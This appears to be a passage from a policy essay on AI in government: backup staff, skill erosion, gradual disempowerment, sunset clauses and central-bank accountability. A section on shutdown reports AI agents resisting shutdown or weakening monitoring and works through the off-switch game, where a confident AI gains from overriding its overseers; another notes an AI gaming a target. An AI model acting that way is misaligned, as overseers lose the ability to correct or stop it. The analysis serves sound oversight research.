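The same figures help to explain why departments keep so few spare staff. A harmful scorer costs the public £60 million to remove if the caseworkers are still there, and £100 million in harm if they have gone, because the government then leaves it running. Keeping the staff therefore saves £40 million if the scorer turns out to be harmful. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected saving is £4 million, enough to pay 80 caseworkers £50,000 each for one year. Keeping hundreds of people on standby for a decade would be hard to justify on these numbers.

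The case for spare staff is stronger when the possible harm is greater. If the scorer could do £1 billion of harm, the government would remove it with or without spare staff, but having them would save £180 million. Departments may also undervalue removal, because they bear the disruption themselves while other people bear the harm. A department that counted homeowners' losses at half their value would weigh £50 million of harm against £60 million of disruption, and would keep the scorer even if it still had all its caseworkers.

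### Skills that fade without practice

Spare staff are of little use if they have forgotten how to do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, but removes the daily practice that would prepare them to do so. They get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but a fall of that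 size within months is worrying.

Some skills fade more than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their ability to fly by hand had held up fairly well, even where they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Deciding whether a house qualifies for a grant is closer to these tasks than to flying by hand.

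*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that gave up the software that had automated its fixed-asset accounting. Its accountants then struggled to do the work themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss of skill while the software was running. A department that asks its caseworkers whether they could manage without the scorer may therefore get an honest but mistaken answer.

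### Systems that outlive the decision to replace them

Governments had trouble retiring computer systems long before they used AI. The US Internal Revenue Service built its master file of individual taxpayers in the 1960s. In 2004 the agency began processing some returns on a replacement, but it later gave up on that version and started another, and it was still relying on the old file in the 2020s. It couldn't stop collecting tax while it changed systems, and decades of changes in tax law were written into the old code.

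Even a notorious system can be hard to retire. The British Post Office planned to replace Horizon, the accounting system behind its wrongful prosecutions, by 2025. But the replacement it was building ran late and far over budget, so it extended its contract with Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier. Later versions of Horizon were more reliable than the early ones, so keeping it was less reckless than it sounds. Still, everyone at the Post Office must have known the system's history by then, and they had no replacement ready.

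Language models should be easier to replace than these systems, because a rival model can often follow the same written instructions. That is partly why the Pentagon could bring in new suppliers so quickly. A scorer trained on thousands of past decisions is harder to replace, because nobody wrote down the rules it applies, so the department can't give them to a new system.

### Gradual disempowerment

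In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that dependence of this kind could spread until humanity loses control of its future, even if no AI system plots to seize power. They observe that governments and economies have served people's interests partly because they needed people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers. These people can strike, refuse orders or leave, which gives those in charge a reason to listen.

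If AI does more of the work, a state has less reason to listen to its citizens. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, and runs its offices and army with AI, can ignore its citizens and still function. They may still have the vote, but they have less power to defend it. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to lobby for laws that favour it, and people may come to see all this as normal as AI produces more of their culture. Each step can be sensible on its own, because any department or firm that refused to use AI would fall behind those that used it.

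In the previous examples, somebody wanted to switch the system off but found it too expensive. Here, political will fails because the people who want to switch it off no longer have any leverage over those who could, and no election manifesto can fix that.

The critic Tom Davidson doubted in 2025 that the process would go this far if AI systems reliably did what people wanted. Citizens could then use AI themselves, for example to scrutinise laws or to bargain on their behalf. A state can also depend on something without losing control of it. Rich countries cannot do without electricity, but they still regulate its suppliers and sometimes replace them. And democracies spend heavily on pensioners, although most of them have stopped working and would be of little use as soldiers.

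Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have children who work, and that nobody has tried a democracy in which almost no one's labour is needed. Both points are true, but the second also means there is no direct evidence for their prediction. The removal of Claude complicates both sides' arguments. It shows that a determined government can still get rid of a system its own military relied on in a war, but the department ended up with more AI suppliers than before and was no less dependent on AI.

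The evidence on skills and old computer systems gives good support to the claim that automation makes itself harder to reverse. That is reason enough for a government to keep its caseworkers in practice, even though the stronger claim, that this will end in permanent loss of human control, remains speculative.

### Systems that accept being switched off

Some AI agents have acted to avoid shutdown or to weaken the monitoring of their own behaviour, in tests and occasionally in real use. Developers have started to write rules against this. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which *THE Journal* described that month. The draft requires a model to accept shutdown, and to let a task fail if the model can finish it only by getting around a rule. At the time, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide its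 development of models from 2027.

A model could also have reasons of its own to accept shutdown. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A system that wants what people want, but is unsure whether its plan will achieve it, can benefit from letting a person stop it. Suppose an AI ruler thinks its plan has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead without asking is worth

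0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it lets an official decide, and the official always recognises a bad plan and stops it, the value rises to

0.6 × 10 = 6

Real officials make mistakes. If the official misjudges good and bad plans alike with probability e, letting the official decide is worth 6 − 10e. Only if the official is wrong less than 40% of the time is this better than going ahead.

Now suppose the ruler is 90% sure that its plan is good. Going ahead is worth 8 and letting the official decide is worth 9 − 10e, so deferring is better only if the official is wrong less than 10% of the time. The more confident the ruler is, the more reliable the official must be for the ruler to have a reason to defer. This incentive is therefore a poor way to control a system that is more capable than its overseers, and a worse one if the system is overconfident.

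A flat rule like Microsoft's avoids the problem, because the model must accept shutdown even when it is confident that the official is mistaken. The rule will sometimes stop a good plan, but that seems acceptable, since a society can usually restart a good system but may not get another chance to stop a bad one. However, training may not instil the rule reliably, just as it does not reliably correct a faulty scorer. Testers can order a shutdown during a realistic task and see whether the model complies, though a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

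The rule also has to specify whose shutdown orders the model must obey. A model that obeyed anyone would be easy to sabotage, and one that obeyed only a foreign developer would give that company a veto over the government. Even a fully obedient model only makes disconnection technically possible, and the housing department would still need another way to decide grants the next morning.

### Staff, suppliers and rehearsals

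The department can keep some caseworkers practised without employing all 42 that it would need to decide 2,000 applications a day by hand. It could send a random 5% of applications to caseworkers who decide without seeing the score. That would be 100 applications a day, or about two full-time jobs. Twenty officials could share the work if each spent roughly one day a fortnight on it. If the scorer were switched off, those twenty could decide 960 applications a day, almost half the total, and help train the other caseworkers the department needed. The department could also compare the caseworkers' decisions on the random 5% with the scorer's.

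The Claude case supports using several suppliers more than it supports any other remedy. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic, and he told a podcast in March that he wanted all the main developers' models, as Fortune (2026) reports. The second supplier has to be in use, with its security approvals complete, before the first is switched off, or the department may still face the months of certification that contractors warned about. But a second supplier doesn't help citizens who want a person to decide, and it may make a government more comfortable with having no people left who can make the decisions.

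Rehearsed shutdowns test all of these arrangements at once. Netflix engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off the company's own servers at random during working hours, when staff are there to fix any weaknesses this exposes. A housing department could switch off its scorer for one day every three months. It might learn that the tax office had been using the scores, or that the payments software couldn't run without them. At £20 million a month, four days a year would cost about £2.7 million, and probably less because staff could prepare. If the rehearsals cut a 12-month transition to four months, the cost of removal would fall from £240 million to £80 million, and removing the harmful scorer would be worth the cost after all.

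A one-day rehearsal shows little about how the department would cope in its third month without the system, because caseworkers can work late and clear the backlog by the weekend. Managers who know the date can also bring in extra people. Some rehearsals should therefore last a week or two and come without warning, with exceptions for urgent cases such as a family whose boiler has failed in January. An independent auditor should publish how many decisions the department managed to make and how many were wrong. People could then check whether an AI technocracy meets Sætra's condition that it must have a backup, and ministers would have a real choice when a system's legal authority came up for renewal.

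## Making an AI system's authority expire

A system's legal authority comes up for renewal only if the law granting it has an end date, and most laws don't. A minister who is happy with the grant scorer therefore never has to ask permission to keep it. Under a sunset clause, the minister has to win a vote to renew the authority before it lapses.

### Who has to agree

Suppose that changing the law takes the consent of a lower house, an upper house and a president. Without a sunset clause, all three must agree to end the department's power to use the scorer, so any one of them can keep the power in force by doing nothing. With a sunset clause, all three must agree to keep it, so any one of them can end it by doing nothing. If each favours the scorer with probability q, independently of the others, its chance of surviving is

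without a sunset clause = 1 − (1 − q)³

with a sunset clause = q³

The clause cuts the chance of survival from 87.5% to 12.5% when q is 0.5, and from 99.9% to 73% when q is 0.9, so it also endangers systems that nearly everyone wants.

In practice, legislatures don't decide independently of the executive. A party that controls both can renew a power as easily as it could have repealed it. For a parliamentary government with a secure majority, an expiry date mainly forces a debate.

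That debate can still be useful, because an agency that needs legislators' votes has a reason to answer their questions. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, argue that a legislature otherwise has little hold over an agency that has drifted from its purpose. It can threaten the budget, but the agency is usually part of a large department, and nobody believes legislators will defund the whole department over one small part. An expiry date lets legislators single out the agency. Baugus and Bose quote a Texas state senator, Carl Parker, who said legislators had little chance of getting answers about an agency unless it needed their vote.

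### What happened in the American states

In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then head of the US financial markets regulator, suggested to President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency be abolished within ten years of its creation, before the industries it regulated could capture it. Roosevelt laughed and did nothing. The idea returned in 1976, when Colorado passed the first state sunset law (McMurtry 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*). By 1982, 36 states had one.

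By 1990, 12 of those 36 states had stopped using their sunset laws. The reviews took a lot of time and money, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and far fewer agencies closed than supporters had hoped. Alabama's legislature took on more reviews than it could carry out seriously. South Carolina gave up in 1998 after finding that its reviews cost much more than they brought in, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006).

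The easiest closures also seem to have come first. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, counts 271 state bodies terminated within six years of Colorado's law, but only 54 more by January 1989. In a later sample of 505 reviews in 11 states, Baugus and Bose found that 104 (21%) ended in elimination. Most of those were in Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share was about 11%.

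Texas has one of the more successful systems for reviewing agencies before their authority expires. An agency there usually gets a 12-year term. Before the term ends, the agency evaluates itself, and the permanent staff of a separate body, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, then investigate it, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report. The commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the agency continues only if the legislature passes a bill. According to the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 603 agencies and programs have been reviewed since 1977, of which the state abolished 42 and consolidated 54. These totals are inexact, because the commission had already reported 44 abolitions in 2001 and must have changed how it counts.

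Even abolishing an agency may change little. In 2025 the legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its renewal bill. The review had found the commission passive and without a clear vision for its future. But another law moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, so Texans could go on buying tickets. An AI system could keep operating in the same way if parliament ended one department's authority to use it and another department took over the work.

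In Texas, sunset review has a modest record of closing agencies, and its main benefit has been to improve the ones that survive. The legislature adopted 76% of the commission's funding and statutory recommendations in 2025. McMurtry reports that states satisfied with their sunset laws had moved their attention from licensing boards to major agencies, stopped treating closures as the goal and hired enough staff to do thorough reviews. The possibility of closure still gave the reviewers influence.

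### Section 702

Congress passed Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Section 702 let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. The agencies also collected messages that Americans exchanged with those foreigners, and the FBI could search them without a warrant. The campaign group EPIC (2026) says the government now wants to use AI on this data.

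The 2024 deadline led to substantial changes, not all of which restricted surveillance. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) counts 56 changes. Congress wrote the FBI's own rules for approving searches into law, and by the FBI's figures, searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The surveillance critic Goitein (2026) told Congress that the true number may be much higher, because the FBI failed to track all of its searches. Goitein also objected that the same law greatly widened the range of companies the government could compel to help.

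Congress had set the next expiry for April 2026. That month, votes on five-year and 18-month renewals both failed (Michigan Public, 2026), and Congress passed a stopgap lasting until 30 April. The House then approved a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026), and the two chambers agreed on another 45 days. The power lapsed for the first time on 12 June.

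Because the default was reversed, one chamber's refusal was enough to block a renewal that the other had passed. But the lapse did not result from a finding that the programme was bad. Democrats had opposed an extension since President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the lapse on Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to an unrelated voting bill.

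The surveillance also continued after Section 702 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire. In March, a special court reportedly approved a year of collection, so the Brennan Center calculates that the agencies can carry on until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate court order for each target. Six days before the lapse, two senior senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

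In November, intelligence officials asked Congress to restore the power. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. That would largely undo the reversal, because a member who wanted Section 702 to remain expired would have to vote against the entire bill.

Texas and Section 702 differ most in what legislators and the public know before the vote. Texas publishes an independent report on each agency. The court's March order on Section 702 was still secret in December, although two senators had asked in April for it to be published within 15 days. Deadlines made Congress bargain in 2024 and 2026, but the public still lacked the evidence to judge the results.

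### What should expire, and how soon

A sunset clause for the grant scorer could end several different things:

| What expires | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The legal power to use scores | Decisions based on the score | Payments to the supplier, if the contract runs longer |
| The contract | The supplier's service | The same practice, with another supplier's scorer |
| Approval of the model version | Use of that version | A new version with the same fault |
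| Access to the data | Scores that need fresh records | Stored scores, and whatever the model learned from the data |

The legal power matters most, because only its expiry makes parliament ask whether software should score applicants at all. The contract should end no later than the power does. Otherwise, the department would owe money for a system it could not lawfully use, and would cite the waste as a reason to renew the power.

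A 12-year term would be far too long for an AI model. Albania's Diella reached version 4.0 in less than two years, and at that pace a 12-year term would cover about 20 versions. Central bankers also serve for years, but the same person holds the office throughout the term.

Reviewing too often is also wasteful. Suppose a review costs £2 million, a serious new fault appears once every five years on average, and each fault does £12 million of harm a year until the next review finds it. A fault that appears at a random moment waits half a term on average, so

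yearly cost = C ÷ T + r × h × T ÷ 2

where C is the cost of a review, T is the term in years, r is the number of new faults a year and h is the yearly harm from each. A 12-year term costs £14.6 million a year, a four-year term £5.3 million, a one-year term £3.2 million and a three-month term £8.3 million. The best term is about 15 months. If appeals and audits find most faults sooner, it should be longer.

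No parliament could review every system that often. Texas plans to review an average of 22 agencies every two years, and a parliament working at that rate would need 37 years to review the 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register. Parliament should therefore vote only on systems whose outputs determine decisions, perhaps once every three or four years. Approval of the model version could expire every year and at every major update, and a liable signatory and an outside auditor would decide whether to renew it.

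### Evidence for the renewal vote

France has put an end date on a government use of AI. A 2023 law let police and transport operators test software that watches camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned luggage, but only until 31 March 2025. An independent committee found that the results varied widely, and that the software was better at spotting people in closed areas than at spotting abandoned objects. Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway, in a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the transport security bill as first introduced. A later bill, for the 2030 Winter Olympics, proposed to revive the trial until the end of 2027.

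The end date and the evaluation together gave the French public evidence that Americans lacked with Section 702, but they didn't make legislators follow it. Still, an expiry date can shift the burden of missing evidence onto the agency that uses the system. Under an ordinary law, the housing department can keep using the scorer while withholding its error rate, whereas under a sunset clause legislators can refuse to renew the scorer's authority until they get the figure.

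The department and its supplier shouldn't be the only ones to provide evidence, since both want the renewal. An auditor could compare the scorer's decisions with those that caseworkers made without seeing the score, and report how many refusals were overturned on appeal. Caseworkers should be able to comment in confidence, as people can in Texas reviews. Texas reviewers must now also ask whether an agency uses AI, how the agency oversees it and how it affects the agency's work, though an agency might face those questions only once every 12 years.

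### The day after

An abrupt expiry could leave thousands of applicants waiting with nobody to decide their cases. *Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) lists such disruption among the drawbacks of temporary laws, because governments and businesses can't plan around a rule that may expire. A wind-down period helps, such as the one in Texas, where an abolished agency can continue for up to a year. But a long one reduces the pressure on legislators to act. In 2026, Congress could let a surveillance law lapse without having to face the consequences, because the surveillance could continue for nine months.

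The law could instead require the department to return a quarter of its decisions to caseworkers each month, starting on the day the power lapses. The scorer would be out of use after three months, which is about how long the changeover should take if the department has kept its staff. Grants the scorer had already approved would stand. For an AI ruler with general authority over policy, the law would also have to specify who governs next.

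### Lobbying and empty threats

Kysar's broader objection is that expiry dates help lobbyists. Each renewal gives interest groups a reason to court legislators, and gives legislators a chance to ask for donations. Baugus and Bose accept that some of this happens but think it is a side effect, since few legislators would create an agency just to seek donations once a decade. That reply is weaker for AI, because a three-year term would give legislators that chance more than three times as often. The scorer's supplier would lobby at every renewal, while most homeowners wouldn't know about the vote. Published evidence and a fixed timetable would help the homeowners a little.

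Sunset clauses may also make it easier to adopt a bad system. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. A minister could win over doubtful members by promising that the scorer is only a three-year trial. By the third year, the department may depend on it. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) describes a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew until it was extremely hard to repeal.

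Kysar therefore prefers laws that last until someone repeals them, and points out that Congress does correct its mistakes. In 1993, for example, Congress wrote into law a ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, and in 2008 it removed the ban from the statute. But fifteen years is a long time to wait to correct an AI system, which changes within months. Kysar accepts that the case against expiry is weaker for emergency and experimental laws, and giving an AI system authority over public decisions is an experiment.

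The hardest problem arises when nothing can replace the system. If expiry would stop all grants, every legislator will vote to renew, whatever the auditor has found. In the earlier formula, q might then be 0.99, which would give the scorer a 97% chance of surviving even with the clause, so changing the legal default would make little practical difference.

Parliament could deal with this by granting a full term only if the department had recently run without the scorer for a week or two. A department that failed the test would get six months to hire and train caseworkers, then have to try again. Legislators could keep granting it another six months, much as Congress kept extending Section 702, but each time they would have to vote in public to keep a system the department had shown it couldn't do without.

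## Central banks as a model of accountable unelected power

The authority of the first two national banks in the United States also expired. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Congress let the first bank's charter lapse in 1811, regretted it during the financial trouble after the War of 1812, and chartered a second bank in 1816. President Andrew Jackson vetoed that bank's renewal in 1832. The country went through five financial panics before Congress created the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in 1913. The Fed's regional banks began with 20-year charters as well, but Congress removed the end date in 1927.

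Central banks now keep their powers indefinitely. In most rich democracies, unelected officials rather than ministers set interest rates, and these officials are hard to dismiss. They still work under a mandate, publish their reasons and answer questions from legislators, which makes central banks an obvious model for anyone who wants to give an AI system authority over part of public policy.

### Why governments give up control of interest rates

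The best-known argument is that politicians can't be trusted to keep a promise of low inflation, even if they mean it when they make it. Robert Barro and David Gordon set this out in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (1983), building on work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Policymakers dislike inflation, but they would also like the economy to produce more than its natural level, which is what it produces when prices turn out as people expected. In a common version of the model, they minimise

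loss = inflation² + λ × (output gap − k)²

where the output gap is how far output is above its natural level, k is the gap they want, and λ is how much they care about getting it.

Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, labour is cheaper than firms had planned for, and they produce more:

output gap = b × (inflation − expected inflation)

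Given what people expect, the policymakers' best choice is

inflation = λb × (k + b × expected inflation) ÷ (1 + λb²)

If λ is 0.5, b is 1 and k is 2, this comes to (2 + expected inflation) ÷ 3. Policymakers who promise zero inflation, and whom the public believes, will then prefer 0.67%. A public that sees this coming expects 0.67%, in which case the policymakers prefer 0.89%. Expected and actual inflation settle where they are equal:

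inflation = λbk = 1%

At that point, inflation matches what the public expects, so output is at its natural level. Inflation is one point higher with no gain in output, and the loss is 3, compared with 2 at zero inflation. Promising zero inflation doesn't help, because the public knows that breaking the promise would cut the loss from 2 to 1.33.

As a solution, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that the government appoint a "conservative" banker, who cares less about output than the public does. With a λ of 0.1, inflation settles at 0.2%. But this banker also does less in a recession. If a shock takes 3 points off output, policymakers with the public's λ would offset 1 point of it, and the conservative banker only about 0.27. Rogoff therefore wanted a banker who was more conservative than the public, but not one who cared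 about inflation alone.

Carl Walsh thought a well-designed contract could remove the need for a central banker with a particular personality. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), the banker loses a fixed amount for every point of inflation. Setting that amount at 2λbk, which is 2 here, reduces average inflation to zero while the banker still responds to recessions as the public would want. Bennett McCallum objected the same year that the contract only moves the problem to the government, since a government tempted by surprise inflation will also be tempted not to enforce the penalty.

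Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Fed, raised a more basic objection in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), writing that the central bankers he knew were not trying to push output above its natural level. If k is zero, the extra inflation disappears, and so does this reason for constraining policymakers. But Blinder was describing central bankers who were already independent, and a minister facing an election may well have a larger k. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. That fits the theory, although countries that particularly dislike inflation may both create independent central banks and vote for governments that keep prices stable.

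### How central bankers answer for what they do

In Britain, the Bank of England Act 1998 gives a nine-member committee the power to set interest rates. The committee normally meets eight times a year and publishes how each member voted. The governor serves a single eight-year term.

| Device | How it works in Britain | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Published target | The chancellor sets it in writing every year | 2% since 2003 |
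| Open letter | The governor explains any miss of more than one percentage point | First in 2007, dozens since |
| Hearings | MPs question committee members in public | Several times a year |
| Dismissal | The Bank can remove a member who is unfit or unable to serve, if the chancellor agrees | Never |
| Override | The Treasury can give the Bank orders in extreme economic circumstances | Never |

An override order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do.

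The Bank of England's leaders often have to answer for their decisions but are rarely sanctioned. Mervyn King wrote 14 open letters as governor, and chancellors' published replies usually backed the Bank. Andrew Bailey stayed in his post when inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, more than five times the target. Much of that inflation came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the letters are meant to open such excuses to scrutiny. Parliamentary hearings have affected careers more than the formal power of dismissal has. In 2017 Charlotte Hogg, a newly appointed deputy governor, resigned after a parliamentary committee that had no power to dismiss her criticised her for not declaring that her brother worked at Barclays.

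New Zealand came closest to Walsh's contract. Under its 1989 Act, the governor agreed an inflation target with the finance minister and could lose the job for missing it. Inflation went above the 2% ceiling in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job, and a new agreement after the 1996 election raised the ceiling to 3%. The Act also let ministers openly substitute another goal for up to a year, but none did. Since 2019 a committee has made the decisions, so a missed target is no longer the governor's failure alone. The 2021 Act that replaced the 1989 Act kept the committee. Adrian Orr won a second term as governor in 2022, when inflation was above 7%, and resigned in 2025 after a dispute about the bank's funding.

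An unused power can still deter, so these records don't show that the penalties are ineffective. They do suggest that anyone designing a mandate for an AI system should not expect a target alone to get anybody dismissed. A missed target nearly always has several possible causes, and the minister who would have to act on it usually has reasons to avoid a dispute.

### Which tasks a democracy can delegate

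Paul Tucker, who was deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried in *Unelected Power* (2018) to work out when a legislature may legitimately put a decision out of politicians' reach. His tests are, roughly:

- The legislature can specify the goal.
- The public's preferences about it are fairly stable, and failure would be costly.
- Politicians would struggle to stick to the policy themselves.
- The agency's tools can be expected to work, and there are outside experts who can judge how it uses them.
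- The agency won't have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.
- Legislators are able to oversee both the agency and the arrangement as a whole.

Tucker adds that the law must set the agency's purposes, powers and procedures, that the agency must publish the principles it will follow where it has discretion, and that everyone should know in advance who decides what in an emergency.

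The home-insulation scheme does badly on these tests. Ministers don't gain by surprising homeowners, so they could keep their promises without an outsider, and choosing between city flats and farmhouses decides who gains. Flood defence is a harder case because voters reward relief more than preparation, which gives politicians a real commitment problem. But a system that decided which coastal towns to give up would be making about as large a choice between winners and losers as a government can. It could perhaps set the safety standard for sea walls, once parliament had decided which towns to protect.

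Alesina and Guido Tabellini reached similar conclusions with a formal model in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007 and 2008). In their model, politicians want to win elections, whereas bureaucrats want to appear competent to their peers and future employers. Bureaucrats do better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, and where short-termism or powerful lobbies would distort a politician's choice. Politicians do better when the public's preferences may change, or when compensating a policy's losers requires a package of measures. Pandering models also support leaving technical decisions to bureaucrats. But Alesina and Tabellini's result depends on bureaucrats caring about their reputation, and an AI system has no career to protect, so its developers would have to give it some other reason to do the job well.

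Some critics think even central banks fail the test on winners and losers. The Dutch political theorist Jens van 't Klooster argued in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020) that monetary policy involves distributive choices that its defenders tend to treat as technical. Higher interest rates help savers and hurt people with mortgages. Large-scale bond buying, which central banks took up after 2008, raises asset prices, and the Bank of England noted in 2012 that the richest 5% of British households held about 40% of the assets affected. Defenders usually reply that parliament can correct such side effects with taxes, and that bond buying also saved the jobs of people who owned no bonds.

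That defence is weaker when the central bank has to choose between goals itself. In 2022 the European Central Bank began to favour companies with lower emissions when it bought corporate bonds. Its treaty requires it to support the EU's general economic policies as long as prices stay stable, but doesn't rank those policies. Van 't Klooster and Nik de Boer had argued that the bank's newer measures went beyond anything legislators had authorised, and proposed that elected institutions tell it which secondary goals to pursue. An AI system with a vague mandate would need such instructions even more, since it might rank its goals through a weight in a model that nobody had thought of as a policy.

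### The fight over the Federal Reserve

American law protects the Fed's seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, so a president should normally fill only two seats in four years. The president can remove a governor early only "for cause", and no president tried to in the Fed's first 111 years. In a post in August 2025, William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, accused the governor Lisa Cook of having committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. She denies it. President Trump called on her to resign within half an hour of the post, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. Cook sued and stayed in office under a court order.

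Prosecutors meanwhile investigated the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, over his Senate testimony about renovating the Fed's buildings. Powell (2026), in *Statement from Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell*, called the renovation a pretext and said the real reason was that the Fed had not followed the president's preferences on interest rates. A judge agreed and quashed the subpoenas sent to the Fed, finding that the government had offered no evidence of any crime "other than displeasing the President" (CBS News, *Judge quashes subpoenas sent to Federal Reserve*). He also counted more than 100 public statements in which Trump or his officials criticised Powell and pressed him for lower rates (JURIST, *US federal judge will not reconsider quashed subpoenas*).

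A single Republican senator, Thom Tillis, then exerted a good deal of influence by pledging to block Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to succeed Powell, until the investigation was over (Axios, *It's been a weird 24 hours for the Fed*, 2026). Prosecutors closed the case on 24 April, and Warsh took over in May. In June the Fed's rate-setting committee, including Warsh, voted 12–0 against the cut that Trump wanted (Kuttner, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*, 2026).

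The Supreme Court ruled for Cook on 29 June, five to four. It rejected the government's argument that courts may not review a president's reasons, and held that "cause" must clear a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Under a lower threshold, any misstep in a governor's past could serve as a pretext for removal, and the governor would have that in mind when voting. Cook had been entitled to some explanation of the evidence, and a way and a deadline to respond, and a social media post did not meet those requirements.

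The ruling gives Lisa Cook limited protection. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify dismissal, and a footnote allows Trump to try again. The White House then set up a "committee of inquiry" consisting of the president's top economic adviser and two other Trump appointees. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, and that the committee reserved the right to hold her absence from the hearing against her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to 14 December.

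The law is only part of the reason the Fed has kept its independence so far. Presidents refrained from testing its legal protection for more than a century, and when one did, the outcome depended on a fifth vote in the Supreme Court, a senator from the president's party and officials who didn't give in. Congress could also repeal the protection at any time. The administration's tools were all accountability measures: an inquiry into public spending, questions about testimony and dismissal for misconduct. A governor who had committed fraud should face them, but they become a means of control when the people who judge the charge work for a president who wants a different interest rate.

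### Giving the mandate to a machine

People have proposed putting monetary policy itself on autopilot. The economist Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate and said that a computer could replace the Fed. In 1993 John Taylor published a formula that roughly matched what the Fed had recently been doing:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

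With inflation at 4% and output at its natural level, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of 7%. In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Fed publish its own rule, compare it with Taylor's and explain departures, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill is a useful precedent for AI because it would have left the decision with people but required them to justify disagreeing with the formula.

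Under Sætra's AI technocracy, a machine would hold delegated power, the political process would set its goals, and a human council would check the results. This formal structure resembles a central bank's, but most of what makes central banks accountable would be missing or much weaker.

Inflation is a single number, and a separate statistics office usually measures it. Few other public goals are so easy to check. A housing system told to reduce the number of cold homes could meet its target by heating those just below the temperature threshold and ignoring the coldest. Charles Goodhart, later a member of the Bank of England's first rate-setting committee, warned in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. A capable AI system would search harder for such loopholes than a committee of economists does.

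Central banks also make very few decisions. MPs can review all eight of the Bank of England's rate decisions in a year and ask each member of the rate-setting committee about every vote. A scorer that decides 2,000 applications a day makes more decisions in an hour than the committee makes in a decade, so legislators could examine only its rules and average results.

When MPs question a central bank governor, they question someone who voted on the decision, will remember the answer and may have to defend it at the next hearing. If MPs lose confidence in the governor, dozens of economists could do the job. The replacement need not share the old governor's views, whereas a new version of the same AI model may well share its predecessor's faults.

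Those economists also provide criticism. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Fed, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after its failures over inflation and found serious problems, including out-of-date software. He could do this because he had done the same kind of work. If an AI system forecasts floods better than any person can, its only real peers are other AI systems, and nine copies of one model would not check each other as well as nine committee members do.

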